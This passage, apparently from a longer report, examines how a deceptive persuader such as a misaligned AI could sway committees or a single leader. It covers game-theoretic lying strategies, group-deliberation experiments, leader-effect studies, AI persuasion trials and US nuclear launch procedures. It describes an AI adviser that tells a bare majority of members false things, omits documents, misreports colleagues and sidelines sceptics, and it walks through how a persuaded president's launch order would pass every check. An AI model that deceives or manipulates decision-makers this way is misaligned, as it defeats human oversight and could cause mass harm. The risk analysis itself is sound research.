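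The lobbyist's free choice of test also matters, as Akkar shows with a counterexample. Suppose the lobbyist has only two tests. One leaves people either 20% or 80% sure that the policy is good, and the other leaves them either certain that it's bad or 60% sure that it's good. The strict member enacts 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones, while the lenient member enacts all the good ones and 67% of the bad ones, so neither is better in every respect. Akkar also assumes that when several patterns of behaviour are stable, the members settle on the one the lobbyist likes best. In another stable pattern, each member might investigate because they expect their colleagues to, and a committee might then catch more bad policies.

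### If the persuader can lie

The most doubtful assumption for this subject is that the persuader publishes an honest test. A company's drug trial may fit this assumption, since regulators can inspect the data. A misaligned AI system or a plotter would face no such check. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that binds nobody and has no direct downside for the sender. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that cheap talk is often the more realistic model, because many persuaders can't credibly commit to a policy of revealing information.

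Losing the power to commit usually hurts the persuader. Suppose a leader with sole authority thinks there is a 40% chance that a proposal is good and will approve it only if that chance is at least 50%. An adviser who wants approval regardless would call the proposal good whether or not it was. A leader who reasons perfectly knows this, ignores the adviser and refuses. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) measures the value of commitment as the gap between what a persuader can achieve with and without it. The gap is large here, because the adviser could have won approval 80% of the time with an honest test.

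*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that a persuader who can choose what information to show, but cannot forge it, can sometimes do as well as one who commits in advance. A good track record can also make advice believable, which is how the assistant in Rushing's story gained its influence.

A committee gives a liar another way to be believed. *Persuading part of an audience* (2019) shows that a persuader who needs only some of the listeners can gain credibility by telling the truth to the others. Suppose the committee of nine decides by majority, and each member starts at 40% and votes yes at 50%. If the proposal is good, the persuader privately tells all nine so. If it is bad, the persuader lies to five members chosen at random and tells the other four the truth. A member who hears that the proposal is good knows this could be a lie, but the chance that it is true is now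 about 55%:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 5/9) ≈ 0.55

So five members always vote yes, and the proposal always passes. The persuader needs no commitment to stick to this strategy, because with five votes secured, lying to the other four gains nothing. Under unanimity the strategy fails, because the persuader would have to lie to all nine members and none would have any reason to believe the message. Against listeners who reason this way, the liar always wins under majority rule but always fails under unanimity or with a sole decision-maker.

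An unusually careful member could see through the scheme by realizing that their vote matters only if exactly five people heard good news, which happens only when the proposal is bad. But the persuader can respond by lying to six members instead of five. Good news is then true exactly 50% of the time, which is still enough, and no single vote ever changes the result. *Persuading Strategic Voters* reports a similar pattern for persuaders who can commit. Unless the rule requires unanimity, the best strategy that still works on careful voters leaves none of them with a decisive vote.

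In other models, advice from a biased expert can also hurt a group. In Jeong (2017), *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers*, members may disregard their own information and vote the expert's way, even though they know the expert has an interest in the result. Schnakenberg, in *Expert advice to a voting body*, shows that an expert can manipulate a vote so that every voter is worse off on average. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, prove that in a large election, coordinated private messages can produce any result with almost no commitment, while public messages change nothing.

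The simplest defence against private lies is for members to tell each other what they heard. In the committee of nine, at least three members are always told the truth about a bad proposal, and one conversation with any of them would expose the contradiction. A human lobbyist who tells nine ministers different things runs a serious risk of being caught this way. An AI assistant that each minister consults privately runs the same risk only if the ministers discuss its advice with each other and don't ask it to explain the discrepancy.

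The comparison between leaders and committees also depends on the assumption of perfect reasoning. The sole decision-maker was safe from the liar only because they ignored every unsupported claim. A real president may believe a trusted adviser, and then no one else has a vote to block the decision. A committee has more people who might doubt the claim, but this helps only if the doubter speaks up and the others listen.

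### How real groups deliberate

Experiments suggest that groups often fail to share what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full evidence. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. Fewer than a quarter did when each member saw only some of the candidate's good points, although the four members together still had all the facts.

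The groups spent their time on what everyone already knew. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. A minister who alone knows why a plan is dangerous may therefore never mention it, or may mention it only once before the discussion moves on. A persuader who supplies the background paper that everyone reads strongly influences what the meeting discusses.

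Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leans, which psychologists call group polarisation. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which about 60 people in Colorado discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in ten small groups, half from liberal Boulder and half from conservative Colorado Springs. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, and the members of each group disagreed less among themselves. So if a persuader has moved several committee members slightly towards a proposal, discussion may increase the group's support enough to win approval, while a committee that leans against the proposal may become harder to persuade.

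The evidence on dissent is more encouraging. In experiments that Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), students said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, but made only a quarter as many errors when one actor answered correctly. A single open dissenter can make it easier for others to say what they see, so the last sceptic on a committee can affect other members' votes as well as casting their own. A persuader therefore has a strong reason to win over that person or get them out of the room, as the assistant in Rushing's story tried to do with the politician's adviser.

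None of these experiments included a skilled persuader, and the stakes were low. People might share a warning more readily if millions of lives depended on it, though they might also be more afraid to contradict a leader. The experiments do show that nine people deciding together don't provide nine independent checks.

### One adviser for the whole committee

A committee's main advantage is that its members make different mistakes. If nine people each have a 70% chance of judging a proposal correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they all follow the same adviser, who is right 80% of the time, each member does better than by relying on their own judgement, but the committee is right only 80% of the time.

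Kawamura and Vlaseros observe that it is natural for a committee to give weight to a shared expert opinion, which may well be better than what each member knows, yet experts are often accused of having too much influence. *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* finds that when one expert is trying to persuade all the members, a committee of more than five is never strictly better for society than a smaller one.

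An adviser who wants to mislead can choose when to be wrong and be right the rest of the time, which makes them more dangerous than one who makes honest mistakes. The committee of nine then offers about as much protection as one person, as in the earlier arithmetic.

Using AI models from different companies may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The similar tariff formulas from four popular models may be a political example.

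However, models that make similar mistakes don't necessarily share a plan. Two models may both misremember a fact, but if one lies to a minister for its own purposes, another company's model may not repeat the lie. The second model could expose a deception that depends on invented facts, unless it had the same aim or relied on the same corrupted source. It would be a weaker check on a bad argument that most models find convincing.

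A shared adviser can also make a colleague's approval useless as evidence. Tom approved the proposal without examining it because he believed that Priya had read the report and judged it for herself. If she had instead asked an AI assistant to summarise it, and the persuader controlled that assistant, her approval would give him no evidence about the proposal. His estimate should then stay at 0.5, and he should refuse. But if he doesn't know how she reached her view, he will still raise his estimate to 0.75 and approve.

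## Do individual leaders change what countries do?

Winning over a president or a committee achieves little if the country would have taken the same course anyway. Writers have long disagreed about how often this is true. Tolstoy thought leaders were little more than labels for events beyond anyone's control, while Thomas Carlyle thought a few great men made history. The sociologist Max Weber thought individuals could matter a great deal, but only where bureaucracy or established custom didn't constrain them.

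Comparing a country's record under different leaders can't show whether the leaders caused the differences, because leaders don't take office at random. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast. If growth falls and a new leader takes over at about the same time, the slump may have brought the leader to power. A country that expects an attack may choose a former soldier to lead it. A fair test needs changes of leader that are unrelated to how the country is doing.

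### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders' deaths in office because a heart attack or plane crash can happen whether a country is doing well or badly. They listed all 1,108 national leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Apart from those killed in coups, 105 died in office. Assassins killed 28 of them, and Jones and Olken left these out because an assassination may be a response to events. Of the other 77 deaths, 65 had natural causes and 12 were accidents. They could compare economic growth before and after 57 of these deaths. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar, and economic growth didn't predict when they would die.

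For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Good leaders die as well as bad ones, so growth should rise after some deaths and fall after others, and on average it hardly changed. They tested whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than the country's usual ups and downs.

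Suppose a country's growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σ. If leaders made no difference, the gap between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders do differ, and each successor's ability is unrelated to the predecessor's, the variance rises by 2θ². Here θ is the extra growth under a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six. The ratio of the actual variance to the variance expected from luck is then:

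J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

Jones and Olken found that J was 1.312, so growth changed more around these deaths than we would expect by chance. With σ at 6 percentage points, θ is 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is a large effect, since an economy that grows at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one that grows at 2% takes 35.

The statistical evidence is reasonably good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would turn up about 6% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's two tests and about 2% of the time on the other. When they treated each death as if it had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused the changes.

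Mozambique is one example. Its president, Samora Machel, set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets, multi-party democracy and peace with the country's insurgents. The economy then grew by an average of 2.4% a year.

The overall effect came from autocracies. After the deaths of 29 autocrats, the estimate of θ was 2.1 percentage points. After 22 deaths in democracies, growth varied no more than usual. Among the autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and undetectable in those with them, although these groups contained only 9 and 15 deaths. It was also much stronger where there was no legislature. This is roughly what Tsebelis's theory of veto players would predict, since a leader who needs nobody's agreement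 can change more.

In the poorest countries, however, even autocrats had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken suggest that these countries' governments may have been too weak for a leader to have much influence. Someone who persuades a ruler therefore also needs a state that can carry out the ruler's wishes.

### Could it be noise?

Growth figures are erratic, and it is easy to mistake luck for a leader's influence. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) took data on US cities and shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served, so that the mayors no longer matched the years they had governed. The shuffled terms still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment. Good years tend to come together, so a mayor whose term happens to fall on them appears to have caused them.

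Berry and Fowler built a test around this problem. They measured how much of the variation in growth from 1876 to 2010 could be explained by which leader was in office, then shuffled the leaders within each country 1,000 times and measured it again. The real terms explained 27.5% of the variation, against an average of 24.4% for the shuffled ones, and only three shuffles explained more than the real order. This gap understates the effect of leaders, because shuffled terms still overlap with real ones and so pick up some of that effect. After allowing for this, Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken found.

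They also found little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies, but a clear effect in countries that had switched between democracy and autocracy. The effect was slightly larger in permanent autocracies, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The same test showed that US governors influenced tax revenue and property crime but not income or employment, and it gave little evidence that chief executives affect how well their companies perform.

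This method also deals with an objection to the study of deaths, which is that losing a leader suddenly may disrupt a country whoever takes over. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, such disruption could make the earlier method find leader effects where none existed, while their own test was much less sensitive to it. Jones and Olken had tried to guard against this by repeating their analysis without the first two years after each death. The effect remained for autocrats, and growth tended to rise slightly after an autocrat died, which is hard to explain by disruption.

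The growth figures are another weakness. Jones and Olken took theirs from the Penn World Table, a widely used database of national incomes. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) compared the version Jones and Olken used with the next one and found large differences. For the same period, Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one. Results that relied on annual figures were less likely to hold in the newer version than results based on ten-year averages, with five-year averages in between. Berry and Fowler reached an estimate similar to Jones and Olken's using a different database, which lessens this concern.

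Even if leaders matter in general, it is very hard to tell which ones made a difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions to economic growth of 650 leaders who had each served at least three years. It found a contribution distinguishable from zero for only about 45 of them. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave more accurate estimates than using the average growth rate under each leader. The best performer on the list was the famous Seretse Khama of Botswana, and the worst was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led other countries to impose crippling sanctions.

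Easterly and Pennings start from a spread of ability similar to the one Jones and Olken found, and show that the growth record of one leader is weak evidence of that leader's ability. They don't conclude that leaders are unimportant. If an adviser had been steering a leader towards bad economic policies for years, it would probably not be detectable from the growth figures.

### Leaders and war

Economic growth is very different from catastrophe, and the evidence on war is less clear. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders' deaths, even among countries already fighting. They warn that because conflicts are rare, their sample may be too small to detect an effect.

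*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Comparing countries whose leaders were assassinated with peaceful ones would be misleading, because assassins may be more likely to strike in troubled times, whereas whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. After an autocrat was assassinated, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than after a failed attempt, and on average these moves lasted. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts.

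A chance event affecting one person can therefore change how a country is governed. In this study, however, the change was towards democracy and followed the removal of autocrats. The study doesn't show how much damage a misled leader could do while still in office.

Other researchers have asked whether certain kinds of leader are more likely to start wars. Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, collected data on the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, and leaders who had been rebels, were among the most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Combat veterans were not especially likely to do so, except where civilian control of the armed forces was weak or the regime was extremely autocratic.

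Horowitz and Stam think military service makes leaders comfortable with using force, while combat teaches them what can go wrong. Jacques Chirac, the French president who opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said serving in Algeria had made him especially aware of the risks. Former rebels have already taken a gamble that usually fails, so they may be unusually willing to take another.

Dangerous regions might produce both more wars and more leaders with military backgrounds. Horowitz and Stam control for this statistically, and their results hold among leaders who came to office in the most nearly random way. Still, future leaders are not randomly assigned to combat, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from leaders' deaths.

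Horowitz and Stam later wrote a book with Cali Ellis, *Why Leaders Fight*, which extends the work to other parts of leaders' lives. *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* (Ellis, Stam and Horowitz, 2016) summarises the book's main claim, that family, work and military experiences strongly shape a leader's willingness to go to war. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the book finds that the risk of war is higher under older leaders, especially in democracies, and under leaders who took power in a coup, while education matters less. The reviewer compares the book's predictions to weather forecasts because they are so uncertain.

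Horowitz and Stam argue that experiences shape a leader's beliefs and attitude to risk, which then have to pass through domestic politics before they become policy. Even Mao and Stalin, they note, had to work within the limits of a party central committee. They also cite other work, including Saunders (2011), on how leaders' beliefs affect decisions to intervene abroad. A persuader would try to change those beliefs directly, but would be competing with convictions that a leader may have held since early adulthood. Any new belief would still have to pass through domestic politics before it led to a war.

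### Replacing a leader and persuading one

A new leader brings different priorities, allies and habits, and often different ministers. When Machel died, Mozambique changed its economic policy, its party system and its approach to the insurgents. Persuading Machel that private farms grow more food would probably have changed much less. If replacing a leader changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, changing one of that leader's beliefs should usually change it by less. The estimates are therefore roughly an upper limit on the usual effect of persuasion.

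A single change of mind by a leader can still have a very large effect. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, described the war with Iraq in strictly religious terms, which reportedly prevented peace talks for years. In 1988, a year before he died, he accepted a ceasefire. A study of leaders' deaths can't measure the effect of that decision, because he led Iran both before and after it.

The ceiling is also less secure in democracies than it first appears, because these studies compare leaders with their successors, and both have usually come through the same kind of selection. As Berry and Fowler point out, if elections select only people of similar quality, replacing one with another will make little difference, although putting a random person in office might make a large one. A persuader can influence a president after the election, and a president who comes to believe something voters would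 have rejected may act unlike any leader in the data.

A persuader can also choose which decision to influence and in which direction. When leaders change by chance, a good one is about as likely to replace a bad one as the reverse, but a persuader who wants to do harm will push only toward harm. Such a persuader also has no reason to target economic growth, which depends on millions of people, when a president with almost no influence over growth may still have the power to launch nuclear weapons.

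Finally, we can learn little from averages about decisions that hardly any leader makes. Suppose one leader in a thousand makes a decision that kills millions of people. A sample of 57 leaders would have less than a 6% chance of including even one such leader. The full set of 1,108 leaders in the first Jones and Olken study would still have a one-in-three chance of including none.

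## How well can AI persuade a single decision-maker?

The earlier odds for committees assumed, for illustration, that a persuader had a 20% chance of winning over any one person. Experiments now give a better idea of how often AI systems change people's minds, although nearly all the participants were members of the public and none was a president.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about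 something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the participants' final ratings and the control group's.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nineteen professional canvassers took part in the third experiment.

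| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average, more than the estimated effect of any individual worker or debater. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some of these converts had probably been only mildly opposed, and most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later.

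A lead of this size would matter more with a committee than with one person, because needing a majority greatly lowers the chances of a persuader who converts a quarter of their opponents but barely lowers the chances of one who converts half. If nine members all started out opposed, judged independently and converted at the rates in the experiment, a human persuader would win a majority between 4% and 16% of the time, and an AI about 45% of the time.

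### What gave AI its lead

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message, which averaged 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether practice could make up for this difference, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, the AI systems were still more persuasive by 4.1 points.

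The researchers then made some of the AI systems wait before replying and keep their messages as short as the coached debaters'. Those systems lost their lead over the debaters.

An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

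These systems probably outperformed human persuaders by giving more reasons than a person can type, not through any special insight into the people they were talking to. They would keep that advantage with a minister who spends an hour questioning a chatbot, but would lose much of it with one who reads a single page from each adviser, because a human adviser with a few days to prepare can also fill a page.

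Using more facts doesn't always make a model more persuasive, however. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that telling models to rely on information when arguing made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models less so.

### Is human skill the ceiling?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not greatly outdo trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. They argued that some tasks have a limit beyond which more skill can't improve the result, and that people are already close to that limit in persuasion. They also thought that human slowness makes little difference outside activities such as chess.

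The AI Futures Project replied that persuasive ability probably has a limit, but that there is no reason to expect it at the human level. It argued that people differ greatly in charisma, and that someone who knew only their own village could not have predicted how charismatic Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be. It would find it odd if the best persuader so far were also the best possible.

On this general point, the evidence now favours the AI Futures Project. Champion debaters were not close to the limit of persuasion by text, and their slowness held them back. Newer models also compare better with political advertising than older ones did. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. When Chen and colleagues tested later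 models, a chat raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. The length of the chats may explain part of that gap, since the typical participant read more than 600 words. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by having people and AI systems persuade in the same format.

The prediction was narrower than the reasoning behind it. It was about getting people to act against their own interest, whereas the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured only opinions, which participants could change without losing anything.

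Their fourth experiment did measure an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity tried to persuade some participants to donate, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade others. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

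Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test when discussing an earlier study in which an AI asked people to give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity of their own accord. A £1 donation is even weaker evidence that an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

The prediction also covered teams of trained people using simple automated tools. The debaters and canvassers wrote alone, and the chat software stopped them from pasting in prepared text. Since typing speed seems to have been their main handicap, a team with plenty of prepared arguments might have matched the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their prediction was imprecise, because they hadn't decided how far to allow for human limits such as impatience. The results therefore undermine their reason for the prediction, at least for text, but don't test the prediction itself.

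A leader's resistance to acting against their own interest may offer little protection, because people rarely start a disaster believing it will hurt them. A leader who begins a ruinous war usually expects to win it. A persuader would only need to give that leader a false belief about what their interest requires. That is closer to changing opinions, as in the first three experiments, than to persuading someone to make a willing sacrifice.

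The experiments also suggest that persuasion may have a practical ceiling. Going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added about four points. If the same pattern continued, gaining another four points would take more than 100 claims, or nearly 6,000 words in a 14-minute chat, which is more than most people can read in that time. The limit for an AI that persuades by supplying facts may be the listener's attention, but an AI that found a different method would not face the same limit.

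### Leaders are not survey participants

The people in these experiments earned about £12 an hour, had nothing important to lose, and heard only one side. Leaders differ from them in ways that affect how easily leaders can be persuaded.

Leaders usually know more about their subject than the average study participant. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among more knowledgeable participants (5.4 points) than among less knowledgeable ones (7.0 points). But the difference in knowledge between a finance minister discussing tax and the average participant is much larger than the difference between those two groups.

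They also tend to hold firmer views, and the evidence on whether AI has more trouble changing such views is mixed. AI's lead was larger among participants who disagreed more at the start, perhaps because they had more room to move. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One open conversation with a chatbot may have moved people with strong views less than people with mild ones, but this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The researchers chose the subject because few Americans have settled opinions about it. A president's view of a foreign enemy, built up over 40 years, is probably much harder to change.

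Higher stakes give leaders more reason to check what they are told, as in Caillaud and Tirole's model, and a president deciding whether to go to war can have hundreds of staff do the checking. This protection is weakest in an emergency, when there is little time for it.

The most important difference between these experiments and a leader's situation may be that leaders have rival advisers. None of the experiments let an opponent answer the AI, whereas a leader who repeats a chatbot's argument in a meeting will often hear a rebuttal within minutes, unless everyone in the room has been consulting the same system. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI's advantage over human strangers may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts. A chief of staff who has worked for a leader for 20 years has had time to build trust that a debater typing to a stranger has not.

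All of this suggests that an AI would convert far fewer than 48% of leaders who opposed a grave decision, though we can't estimate how many fewer from this evidence. The AI could also try to persuade several leaders or wait for a better moment.

There is little evidence from outside survey experiments. In July 2026, an Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code and failed, according to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026). Levy and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, also surveyed eight experts, who disagreed about how effective persuasion would be inside AI companies.

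### An assistant that slips in its opinions

In Rushing's story, the politician's assistant works its aims into ordinary help with the day's business, without ever holding a debate. The closest test of this so far is an experiment by Velez and colleagues, who built a chatbot that could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. 3,160 people used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

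In one study, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

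The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few chances to discuss basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to its home page, 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never had a conversation in which basic income came up. But this can't fully explain the small effect, because even if all of it came from the other 60%, it would be less than 0.06 standard deviations among them. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than an argument they deliberately take part in.

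This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could covertly change a whole population's views, but weaker evidence about a leader's assistant. Most people seldom talk about basic income, but a defence minister talks about defence all day, so an assistant would have many chances to promote particular views on it. The chatbot in the study was also instructed to mention its subject at most once in a relevant session. It could not leave documents out of a briefing or misreport what a colleague had written, which is how Rushing's assistant does most of its damage.

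### Trusting the machine too much

An AI adviser may not need to argue if people accept what it tells them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task.

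In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that a cadet had an 8% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, compared with 18% for someone in the comparison group. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in the practice rounds.

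People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, both groups failed to act on correct advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. A leader who trusts an AI too little might likewise disregard its accurate warning.

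The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible, but it is also the weakness that Rushing describes. According to earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more of these mistakes with a system that is nearly always right than with one whose accuracy varies.

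The cadets were students in their early twenties who could check the AI's advice by looking at the shape of a wing. A president who hears that a rival country is about to attack has no check that simple. The experiment therefore gives a reason to think that training helps, but little evidence about how the most senior people would treat advice they can't check.

Another fear is that chatbots push users further in the direction they already lean by flattering them, which would be dangerous if the user were a leader with a bad idea. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people making decisions about matters such as investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot did flatter them, and it offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning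 than against it.

Even so, talking to the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. Participants seem to have discounted the flattery and used the information. This is reassuring about honest chatbots, since their advice also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. It is worrying about dishonest ones, because people who see through a chatbot's flattery may still act on what it presents as fact.

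### Leaders already ask

Some heads of government use these systems. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, according to VnExpress' *AI in government?*. He said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work. His spokesman stressed that Kristersson was careful and did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

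A newspaper published photos of an aide to British Prime Minister Andy Burnham using ChatGPT to work on a speech. New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026) quotes Downing Street's reply that the aide had only asked for feedback on a finished draft. Senior military commanders rely on a different kind of AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that, during the war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had taken before.

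These cases show that a head of government can start using a chatbot before it has had the long trial on less important tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because a prime minister can open an app as easily as anyone else. None of the cases shows that an AI changed a leader's decision.

The Swedish case also weakens the most reassuring result in this research. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the danger because chatbots persuade best in an open argument, which they can't force users to have. But Kristersson said he asked chatbots whether his government should "think the complete opposite", and a leader who asks that starts the argument himself.

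## Could persuading one leader start a nuclear war?

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The decisive group therefore has one member. The president also doesn't have to wait for an attack, because the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

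President Truman took sole authority over US nuclear weapons in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, partly to limit what his generals could do with them. That authority became written policy in 1948. It lets the president order a launch but not carry one out alone. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) draws on public documents and interviews with former officials to describe what has to happen between the order and the launch.

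### From order to launch

A military aide always stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. If the president wants to discuss a strike, officers at the Pentagon's command centre set up a conference. The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's main military adviser, could also give their views. The president does not have to consult any of them or follow their advice.

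To give the order, the president proves their identity to the command centre with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". In about a minute, officers there can turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

The launch crews then compare the codes in the message with codes from their safes. A submarine launch reportedly takes four officers and about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them in flight.

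The land-based missiles belong to squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys together, so no officer can launch a missile alone. But two crews are enough to launch the whole squadron, so its launch would be blocked only if at least four of its five crews refused, and the other squadrons could still fire.

These rules guard against an officer who tries to start a war without orders, but they offer almost no protection against a bad order, because the crews check only whether it is genuine. Officers in an underground bunker don't know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is on the way. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, told the Senate in 2017 that the military presumes orders that come through the chain of command are legal.

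The codes also make impersonation difficult. An AI system that imitated the president's voice perfectly would still fail the identity check, but if it persuaded the president to order a launch, the order would pass every check in the system.

That leaves very few people who know enough to object and could do so. According to Knight-Boyle, they are the senior officers at the command centre that receives the order and, probably, the head of Strategic Command.

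### Other nuclear states

Some nuclear states appear to require several people to agree, but much about their procedures is secret. The entries for Russia and France in this table come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*

| State | Who can order a launch, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|
| United States | The president alone |
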